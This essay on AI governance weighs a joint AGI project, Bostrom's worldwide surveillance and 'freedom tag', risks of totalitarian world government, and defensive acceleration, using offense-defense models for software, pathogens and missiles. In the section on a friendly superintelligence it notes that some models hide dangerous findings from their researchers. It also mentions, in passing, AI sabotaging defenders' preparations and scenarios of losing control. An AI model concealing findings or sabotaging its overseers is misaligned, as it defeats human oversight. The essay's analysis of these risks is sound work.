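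Inspectors also have to know how the chips are being used. The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, much as the same enrichment plant can produce uranium for a power station or a bomb. Prototype monitoring devices can distinguish between these uses, but Barnett doubts that they could yet withstand an attack by a state. Until they can, suspicious governments could insist that the chips be switched off and that rivals be allowed to inspect them, which would also end the ordinary use of AI on those machines.

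Military data centres would be even harder to inspect. Barnett takes the American and Soviet inspections of nuclear sites as a precedent, but the two countries agreed to those only once both could retaliate after any attack. A state that thought it was months from a decisive lead in AI would be much less willing to accept inspection.

MacAskill relies more on incentives. Countries would comply to get cheap AI, profits and trade. This could work well with Brazil or Indonesia, which gain more from the offer than from racing, but it would work least well with China, which could hope to win the race.

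### What a dominant member could do

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a school of thought they call the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to use it for AI research, so that a lead of a few months keeps growing. They expect the state then to turn its lead into weapons and defences that make even nuclear retaliation ineffective, and to be able to stop every other AI programme by force or threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that AI surveillance might then support "an unshakable totalitarian regime".

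The doctrine assumes that the state can control its own AI and that research will not stall while waiting for experiments and factories. Amadori and colleagues describe a rival school that rejects the first assumption and expects humanity to lose control. Another group expects AI to replace many workers without overturning the balance of power. Even a modest chance that the doctrine is right creates a problem for a joint project, because every member has to consider what the strongest member could do after a falling-out.

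Suppose the United States seizes the data centres on its soil just after the project completes AGI, but the other founders use the kill switches in time and refuse to unlock the stored weights. The United States would still have most of the researchers, who know how to train the model again. If training took 100 days on all the project's chips, repeating it on the American half would take 200. In the meantime, the allies would hold the other half, and ASML could stop supplying parts for the machines in American factories.

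Six or seven months and a serious supply problem might well deter a president from trying. But this deterrent weakens as AI improves. Once AI systems can run factories and design new chipmaking machines, the allies lose their main source of leverage, and Forethought acknowledges that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The safeguards therefore work best early on, when the monopoly is not yet worth much.

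A US-only project would lack even these checks, and under open global investment foreigners could do little more than sue. MacAskill's plan improves on both in this respect. Leaving several companies in competition would provide a different kind of check that does not depend on a treaty surviving a crisis, but it would give up most of the ability to pause.

### Whether a monopoly would contain discoveries

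The argument for controlling AI assumes that a discovery made inside a single project would stay there. A monopoly would certainly help with one cause of leaks, which is rivals making the same discovery independently. Two companies found encryption weaknesses separately, but a single project would have no rival searching with an equally strong model.

How long a discovery stayed out of reach would depend on the distance between the project's models and everyone else's. Let R be how many times more computing power the project used than outsiders may use, and a the factor by which better algorithms cut the required computing power each year. Outsiders could train an equally capable model after

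t = ln R / ln a

years. If the project trains with ten times the permitted amount, this gives about two years at threefold progress and seven months at sixtyfold. With a hundred times the amount, it gives about four years or thirteen months. Open models now follow closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so a monopoly could lengthen the adaptation buffer, perhaps by a lot. The estimate assumes that outsiders' algorithms keep improving at the old rate. The project could extend the time by lowering the cap, and a spy who stole its algorithms would shorten it.

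A rival that stole the discovery itself would need no time to reproduce it. The wartime atomic bomb project was among the most secret enterprises in history, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. A recipe might also be easier to steal than a large model, because it might fit on a page while the model takes up a terabyte. Guarding the model's weights with split keys would not prevent a researcher from passing on what they remember of its findings.

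The project would also have to use its discoveries to be worth joining, but using them can reveal them to outsiders. Anyone who analyses a new drug can learn its chemistry. Paying customers in non-member countries could train their own models on the project's answers, and refusing to serve them would break the promise that keeps those countries on good terms with the project. MacAskill's project could release medicines and withhold pathogens, but some useful results, such as a cheaper way to make DNA, would help people make either.

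A monopoly would also come too late for whatever today's downloadable models can already find, since nobody can recall them.

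## The proposal for worldwide surveillance and global governance

Once anyone with a downloaded model can make a dangerous discovery, controlling AI development can no longer keep the discovery secret. Governments would then have to stop people from using it, which would require knowing what everyone was doing. Bostrom argues that doing this reliably would take worldwide surveillance and global governance, which goes further than any of the proposals for controlling AI.

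### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom calls the world *stabilised* against a vulnerability when it has changed enough that the vulnerability won't lead to catastrophe. In principle, this could happen in four ways: people could restrict technological development, human motives could become less varied, states could become extremely good at preventive policing, or global governance could become strong enough to settle the most serious conflicts between states.

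He rejects the first as a general solution. Inventors everywhere would have to stop inventing, and he thinks success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does favour holding back particular technologies. Enriching uranium with lasers, for example, might take less energy and a smaller plant, which would make nuclear weapons easier to produce, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk. But delay only gives people time to develop a defence, and there may never be a defence against some weapons.

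Changing people's motives fails against type 1 vulnerabilities, where one remaining attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. It is more promising for type 2a vulnerabilities, where a few powerful states have reason to strike first. Bostrom points out that a first-strike advantage would be much less alarming between countries as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

For type 2b, where many people each do slight damage, he imagines an action that saves each person a share of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. Making people twice as hard to tempt, so that it took 2 per cent rather than 1, would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures.

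That leaves policing and global governance, which help against different vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: a small group can cause mass destruction | Essential, because some attackers cannot be deterred | Needed if some states refuse to police their own people |
| Type 2a: powerful states gain by acting destructively | Little help, and could make wars worse | Essential |
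| Type 2b: many people each do slight damage | Often unnecessary, because states can punish people afterwards | Essential, to make every state do its part |
| Type 0: a hidden risk causes an accident | Little help | Could hold others back while one developer checks for risks |

Some dangers would require both worldwide surveillance and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom writes that other states could not accept this. He thinks the two measures together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue research. His argument does not require the global authority to be democratic. In theory, a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

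### The freedom tag and its price

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", whose parts he gives deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and people and machines watch the officers for abuse.

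Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was roughly 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, so his figure holds for that year only if one adjusts GDP for lower prices in poorer countries. By 2026, after growth in both population and GDP, the share was about 1 per cent or less by either method. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

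Labour used to be the main obstacle to mass surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, about one for every 180. At that ratio, watching today's world would take about 46 million officers. AI removes most of this work. Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) puts the cost of having AI process the footage from every security camera in the United States at about $30 billion a year. That is around $90 per American, though it leaves out the cameras and the people who would respond to alarms. If the cost of running a model of a given ability kept falling tenfold a year, as it was in early 2025, processing the footage would cost $300 million a year two years later.

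The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the American defence department use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and lost its government contract in early 2026. The department also designated the company a supply chain risk. David Bader, a computer scientist, told the outlet that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be impractical but was now easy, and that the law had not caught up.

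Such systems are also becoming easier to design. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), ChatGPT gave usable help with 33 of 55 direct requests for surveillance advice, including requests for monitoring code and ways to profile individuals. AI could therefore also help private groups watch people, including the officials responsible for monitoring those groups.

### A reason in favour, not a recommendation

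Bostrom says that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a *general* defence against inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction. But he concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true", so someone who thinks the hypothesis 40 per cent likely has about twice as much reason as someone who thinks it 20 per cent likely. Either could consistently oppose the freedom tag, which critics often treat as Bostrom's plan.

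The reason also supports only narrow powers. States would need to be able to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and a global authority would need to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilisation. Neither task requires the power to enforce ordinary laws or social customs. Whether anyone could build the tag and confine it to those purposes is a separate question.

### False alarms among eight billion people

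A monitor that watches everyone will mostly be watching innocent people, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Let b be the share of people who plot an attack in a given year, D the share of plotters the monitor detects, and F the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

b × D / (b × D + (1 − b) × F).

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1 in 10 million, the figure based on Bostrom's guess about undeterrable people. That gives 800 plotters a year among 8 billion people. Suppose also that D is 99 per cent and F is 0.1 per cent.

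| In one year | Plotters | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 792 | 8 million |
| Not flagged | 8 | about 7.99 billion |

*Invented error rates, for illustration only.*

Only about one in 10,000 of the people this monitor flags is a plotter. Bostrom mentions a harsher policy, in which states lock people up whenever unreliable signs suggest more than a 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is almost the same standard. To meet that standard, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000 each year. If it judged everyone once a day, it could wrongly flag someone only once in about 36 million judgements.

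Officers could check each alarm before arresting anyone, since eight million false alarms a year is about 22,000 a day. Bostrom also suggests sending anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would vote on whether to investigate. At this rate, each person on Earth would be asked to vote about once every ten years.

The number of alarms is manageable if the officers who review them can tell guilty people from innocent ones. They could do this for some weapons. Pathogens are harder, because a person developing a vaccine and a person developing a weapon may use the same equipment in the same way for months, and an officer watching the video would need to be a good biologist to tell them apart.

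The eight plotters the monitor misses each year are a worse problem. If each destroyed a city, the world would lose 80 cities in a decade. If any one of them could kill billions, the monitor would have to catch all 8,000 attempts in that decade. For a 99 per cent chance of catching them all, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000. A more sensitive monitor would also raise more false alarms. Surveillance therefore works best against weapons that are terrible but would not end civilisation, and the case for accepting surveillance is weakest for those weapons.

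### Whether states are the greater danger

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely. He points out that states caused the human-made disasters that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population, and he estimates that Communist China and the Soviet Union together probably killed more than 100 million people.

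Tabarrok also argues that such a state would have to stay in power to enforce its rules for centuries, so it would have reason to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and suppress any invention that might enrich a rival group. It would need powerful weapons and AI of its own, and would therefore search for black balls while forbidding everyone else to do so. He adds that governments don't always solve the problems they have the power to solve. Many subsidise fuels and crops that damage the environment, although they could stop.

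One reply is that Bostrom's claim is conditional and that he names many of these dangers himself. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might never be another chance to try something better. In a footnote, he imagines that rulers who had AI police and robot workers might kill much of their own population.

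This reply answers the charge that Bostrom recommends tyranny, but not Tabarrok's main point, which is that, even leaving aside freedom and happiness, the state would fail to reduce catastrophic risk. If Tabarrok is right, the pro tanto reason largely disappears. Bostrom assumes that global governance is *effective*, which implies some willingness to use its powers well. Tabarrok is right that history gives little reason to assume that.

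His death tolls are weaker evidence than they seem. States have killed the most people partly because nobody else has had the means, and a black ball would give others the means. Several of his examples were also wars, which a world authority might have prevented. Still, the record gives good reason to treat such an authority as a danger on the same scale as the one it would guard against.

Tabarrok and Bostrom agree more on practical measures. Tabarrok accepts that modest international monitoring of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk. Bostrom suggests starting with steps such as better tracking of key biological materials and equipment, but warns that such steps would cover only some of the possible dangers.

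### A tyranny with no neighbours

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks what would happen if a bad government never ended. He begins by noting that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Military defeat ended Nazi rule. In the Soviet Union and China, the terror eased after Stalin and Mao died and less fanatical men succeeded them. Caplan argues that economic failure didn't force either of these two regimes to change, since both were most secure when millions were starving.

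The new leaders had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by closing its borders, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually be conquered. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that such a state's subjects would have nowhere to emigrate to.

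Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one.

These guesses allow a rough comparison with Bostrom's reason. Let q be the probability that the world is vulnerable, and f the share of the resulting devastation that a world state would prevent. If devastation and lasting tyranny are equally bad, a world state reduces the total danger when

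q × f > 0.25 − 0.001,

or about 25 per cent. A state that prevented half the devastation would be worth having only if the hypothesis were at least 50 per cent likely. One that prevented nine-tenths would need 28 per cent. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would raise the bar. A carefully designed federation might lower it, since his 25 per cent covers every way in which the world might come under one government.

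In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against totalitarianism better than the present order does. He also thought a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subdue the rest. Caplan replied that the first country could not keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do so. Open AI models trail closed ones by a few months, which supports Caplan's view for now, but a technology explosion could make a lead of a few months decisive.

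Caplan did not expect surveillance by itself to prolong tyranny, because fear already kept ordinary people quiet. He thought the danger to a regime came from secret sceptics within the party, and that brain scans, genetic screening or longer lives for dictators would protect it better than cameras. His argument underrates the freedom tag, which would record everything a rising official said in private or typed on a screen. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that there is some chance AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make lasting tyranny achievable, but notes that no totalitarian state has yet come close to the dominance this would require.

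Caplan's preference for inaction also depends on his doubts about the threats. He concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. In a post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that of all the dangers in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause. By contrast, Hughes (2008) complains in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that people who study catastrophes dwell on the risks of government and neglect those of anarchy.

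### Building the system before it is needed

Bostrom argues that governments may be too late if they wait for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system, because the system would take many years to build and the warning could come only hours or days before the first attack. He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch on the rest at once. But he thinks that starting carefully in calm times might also prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

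He proposes to limit the danger through *structured transparency*. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. Split keys, which MacAskill would use for model weights, could protect stored recordings if several courts each held part of the key.

Live monitoring is much harder to protect from misuse. The AI has to examine the video to detect anything, so whoever controls it could set it to look for protesters instead of bombs. Computing on encrypted data is possible, but it is currently far too slow for live video from billions of people. The courts could not vote on each alarm when an attack might be minutes away, but they could approve the list of things the AI looks for, and independent inspectors could check that nobody had changed it. Bostrom does not say how likely such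 safeguards are to work.

Existing systems are not encouraging. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including licence-plate readers, facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. The researchers found similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. These weaknesses included gaps in regulation and staff who did not follow the procedures meant to keep humans in charge. Centralised systems run by security or military bodies often escaped formal oversight entirely. The six cases were chosen partly for their public records, so they can't show how common these failures are, and none of the systems exists to prevent a civilisation-scale attack. But the freedom tag would also be a centralised security system, and its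 operators would have a much stronger excuse for secrecy.

### Government by a friendly superintelligence

If no human government can be trusted with such a system, a machine might run it instead. *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) argues that new technologies arm small groups and so weaken the states meant to police them. More surveillance by those states would therefore not solve the problem. In Torres's view, the only plausible escape for now is a "supersingleton", a world government run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract.

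A truly friendly superintelligence would avoid several of the problems that Tabarrok and Caplan raise. It would not enrich its allies or need scapegoats, and it could watch for weapons without letting any official see the footage. Torres is also right that whoever governs must be able to enforce the law against people with very destructive weapons.

The claim that nothing else could work is much weaker. Bostrom thinks states are getting better at monitoring their citizens, at least in the physical world, and the falling price of AI surveillance supports this view. Small groups may gain weapons faster than states gain the means to find them, but nobody has shown that they will.

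The proposal also assumes that the machine is friendly, but the hardest part is knowing this before handing over power. Some models already hide dangerous findings from the researchers they work for. A mistake could be permanent, because the machine would not die. The deaths of rulers loosened the Soviet and Chinese dictatorships. There would also be no free country left for comparison, so people would have a harder time seeing that anything had gone wrong.

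Torres uses the argument to support prioritizing research on making superintelligence safe. That advice holds even if other forms of government could cope, because an unsafe superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not anyone put it in charge.

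## The proposal to build defences and keep technology open

Surveillance can prevent a catastrophe only if somebody finds the attacker in time. Supporters of the main alternative to central control assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and that some people will try to use them. They would use cleaner air, safer software and faster vaccines to reduce the harm attacks do. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that restricting access to an AI capability becomes harder as more developers can build it, and that the restrictions block helpful uses along with harmful ones.

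With a million users, each having a 1 in 10 million chance of misusing the technology in a given year, restricting access left a ten-year risk of 9.7 per cent, nearly all of it from the controller. To match that without restricting anyone, defences would have to stop about nine in ten attacks, which is realistic for some weapons but practically impossible for others.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

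In 2002, Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. If a weapon were due in 10 years and a defence against it in 13, the world would be exposed for three years. Delaying the weapon by one year and bringing the defence forward by two would close the gap.

Supporters of containment want to keep the weapon from spreading at all, which is much harder than delaying it for a year. Supporters of plain openness would let both technologies come as fast as people can build them. If AI made everything ten times as fast, the gap between the weapon and the defence would shrink from three years to about four months. But the defence might take ten years to invent and three to install in buildings, and AI might speed up only the inventing. The weapon would then arrive after one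 year and the defence after four, so the gap would still be three years.

Someone also has to decide which technologies are protective. Air filters are an easy case because they can't be used to start a pandemic. AI that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and a missile defence can make a first strike more tempting.

### Defensive acceleration

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up defences that do not give central authorities more power. He called this *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc.

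Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains the proposal by considering what would happen without each of its parts. He objects to plain openness because spreading technology widely without favouring defence would leave everyone in constant danger until somebody took over as protector. If a central authority runs the defences, its own mistakes become a danger, and he cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spread through the air. If people try to hold back technology in general, whoever cheats gets ahead.

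Buterin revised the argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a hostile AI kills almost everyone, mainly with bioweapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker astonishing new technology while everyone else's defences barely improve. He rejects the view that only a dominant power with universal surveillance can protect a vulnerable world. He argues that defenders should mostly "armor the sheep" and do less to "hunt down all the wolves".

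His most detailed example is airborne disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that strengthening the immune defences of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would give an 18-fold reduction, which he concludes would stop even measles from spreading. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would be only just enough, and a tenfold reduction, the low end of his overall estimate, would be too small.

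A fourfold reduction in transmission also requires clean air almost everywhere. If half of infections occur in places without it, transmission falls only to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5 per cent of its former level. The combined reduction is then about sevenfold, which would still stop ordinary flu and the original strain of Covid. This makes the plan attractive even if his figures are too hopeful.

### Resilience and adaptation buffers

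The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did, and want governments to focus on *resilience*, a society's capacity to deal with harm. The measures they propose include early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, legal protection for safety researchers and help for defenders who want to use AI.

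Supporters of keeping technology open oppose nonproliferation because the methods for building AI are already widely known, costs keep falling and criminals can ignore licences. They also consider it brittle, because one flaw can affect everyone if they all depend on a few models, and a society that has relied on keeping a model secret is unprepared when the weights leak.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want competition and open models, but they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. They argue less convincingly that, because information about bioweapons is already online, bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. An AI tutor could help a novice who couldn't use the same information in scientific papers. But their case for controlling dangerous materials still holds, because those controls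 work wherever the attacker got the instructions.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why any particular AI ability becomes harder to contain over time. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from those aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Training the most advanced models keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies able to do it, but matching last year's model keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to an imagined world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces in the soil.

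She therefore wants governments to use the adaptation buffer to prepare power companies for new kinds of hacking, stockpile protective equipment and build factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine. Short delays in publishing models would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts, which would let defenders start sooner.

In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. At the start of 2026, American law still did not require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Toner concedes that if AI brings several new threats within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances." Open models now trail closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months.

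### What they would still restrict

These writers would all keep some controls. Toner supports holding new models back for a while. She thinks chip export controls could limit who trains the most advanced models but would be useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that a government needs a stronger justification for a restriction that addresses harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, Narayanan and Kapoor consider pre-release testing and chip export controls fairly mild, and they accept that restricting the most capable models may help briefly. They also support screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. They ask anyone who wants further restrictions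 to say where those would end, because a government determined to stop AI capabilities from spreading would eventually have to ban open models and control what researchers publish.

Buterin would begin with legal liability for people who use AI to cause harm and, in some cases, for the companies that develop or supply it. He also suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

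If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. Each permission would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt an army's chips. This is strikingly centralised for a programme that favours decentralisation, since any one body could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The arrangement protects well against reckless development but gives each body enormous power to threaten everyone else. Buterin regards it as a way to buy time, since he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

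### When more effort favours the defender

AI will let both attackers and defenders do far more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who gains when both sides increase their efforts. In their main examples, attackers gain at first and defenders later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, but doubling its length closes the gap and makes it much more than twice as useful.

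Their model of software works in the same way. A program has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. They search independently, and nobody adds new flaws. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

If there are 10 flaws and each side finds one, the defender has a 90 per cent chance of having missed the attacker's flaw, so the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, the attacker has an average of 2.5 (5 × 0.5), and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

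The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but someone still has to repair it. If defenders repair only a share r of the flaws they find, the second term becomes N − r × min(N, D), and the results change greatly.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Defenders repair all they find | They repair four in five | They repair one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
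| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

*Expected number of flaws the attacker can use.*

When both sides search equally hard, extra searching eventually helps the defender only if r is above one half. Below that, better flaw-finding tools keep helping the attacker. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them under Anthropic's programme. Some of the remaining flaws will be repaired later, but until they are, giving everyone a better flaw-finder helps attackers more than defenders.

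Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win eventually if full protection at any point makes an attack there fail, and if defenders have the resources to protect every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender sends two interceptors at each, with a 70 per cent chance of success per interceptor. Each missile has a 9 per cent chance (0.3²) of getting through, so 0.9 missiles get through on average. If both sides build ten times as many, the average rises to nine. To stop them all, the defender would need a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way.

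### Repairing software

AI systems already find and repair software flaws well in tests. In a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, they found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They therefore repaired about four of every five flaws they found. In the model above, that rate is high enough for better searching to favour defenders. But outside a contest, defenders also have to make sure that a repair does not break anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools slows defenders in critical industries, but does not hinder attackers.

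Attackers are getting faster too. In some cases, defenders now have only days to repair a flaw after it is disclosed (*International AI Safety Report 2025*). Yet the median time organisations took to install repairs grew by 11 days in a year, and exploiting flaws became the most common way into a victim's systems, accounting for 31 per cent of data breaches (Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*).

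Faster patching alone might not be enough. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers whose numbers grow while a flaw remains open. In the model, exploitation stays limited only if defenders discover flaws faster than attackers multiply and also patch them faster than attackers multiply. In the study's numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defence. Patching becomes fast enough but discovery does not, so the number of exploits grows without limit.

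Buterin still expects software defenders to beat attackers eventually, because developers with good AI could find nearly all the serious flaws in a program before releasing it. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from an AI-generated survey. His reasoning is stronger, since developers can check a program before any attacker sees it. Such checks do little to protect a hospital using old software that nobody maintains.

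### Replacing encryption and stopping pathogens

Encryption should also favour defenders eventually. Only a small number of algorithms are in wide use, and once an organisation replaces a weak one, attacks on that algorithm no longer threaten its new messages. But most organisations take years to replace an algorithm, and messages that spies have already recorded stay exposed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research. Their conditions suggest that vaccines alone are not enough for defence to win, because an attacker could make a new pathogen for which nobody has a vaccine. Pathogens can reach people by only a few routes, however, so defenders could defend a whole route instead of preparing for each pathogen. Clean air, for example, protects against many airborne diseases at once, including unknown ones.

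Clean air would also give vaccine makers more time. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and the G7 countries have since adopted a target of 100 days. Suppose each infected person infects three others after five days. The twentieth round of infection, at day 100, would infect about 3.5 billion people (3^20), so the disease would have spread through much of the world. If clean air and quick tests halved transmission, that round would infect about 3,300 people.

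| Defence | Time available | Time defenders take |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | Days in some cases | Often months; one in eight reported open-source flaws repaired by November 2026 |
| New encryption | Until another laboratory finds the weaknesses kept secret in 2026 | Until mid-2027 for Anthropic and OpenAI, 2030–2035 for American agencies |
| A new vaccine | About two months before a single round infects a million people, in the example above | 326 days in 2020, with a target of 100; mass production takes longer |

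Clean air has no comparable deadline because it has to be in place before the outbreak, and fitting out buildings would take years.

### Who would build the defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, doubts that people will build defences before a problem appears. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began to cause them. He adds that even Covid did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research.

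Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local services to spend money and work together, which they think the American government does badly. A president can restrict a company with one order, so restriction is politically easier even when it achieves less. They cite the earlier success of tools that automatically search for software flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years, anyone could download them, and defenders made them part of ordinary testing. But that took time and money, and teenagers brought down major websites in the meantime.

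Buterin's liability rule would give large companies a reason to pay for defences without waiting for a new agency. It would work less well for a volunteer who maintains free software, or for a small hospital that cannot afford better equipment. A lawsuit after a catastrophe would also come too late, and those responsible may not have survived. Public money would have to cover these cases, and Buterin supports funding open defensive projects that markets neglect.

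Defenders may also need AI nearly as good as the attacker's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, fears that a six-month lead could be decisive, because a more capable AI might sabotage the defenders' preparations or find a strategy they had missed. Tom Davidson replied that physical defences take years to install, so six months should matter little. His reply holds for filters that are already in place, but much less for software, where six months of research could produce a new kind of attack. Buterin shares the worry and so favours spreading AI capabilities, since he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead. He does not conclude that open developers should race to build the most powerful AI.

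### When no defence comes in time

The most serious objection is that a true black ball leaves no time to build a defence, or that no defence against it is possible. A city cannot be protected from a nuclear explosion the way people can be vaccinated against a disease. Kokotajlo agrees that protecting potential victims is preferable where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because they cannot give everyone effective body armour. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, cities would still be destroyed if enough people tried, even with a defence that stopped 99 attacks out of 100.

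Supporters of resilience can reply that central control also fails if the discovery is easy to repeat. As costs fall along the curve Toner describes, more people can try to repeat it each year, so control would have to become steadily more intrusive to remain as effective.

This reply works well for software and much of AI, but not for every weapon that lacks a defence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the need for enriched uranium made nuclear nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable. Even when a discovery is easy to repeat, a year's delay is worthwhile if vaccines or repairs could be ready by then.

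If a weapon is cheap, easy to rediscover and impossible to defend against, neither building defences nor Bostrom's worldwide surveillance works for long. The surveillance would still have to catch almost every attacker. The remaining hope is to recognise such a weapon before anyone knows how to make it and stop the research that leads there, as scientists are trying to do with mirror life.
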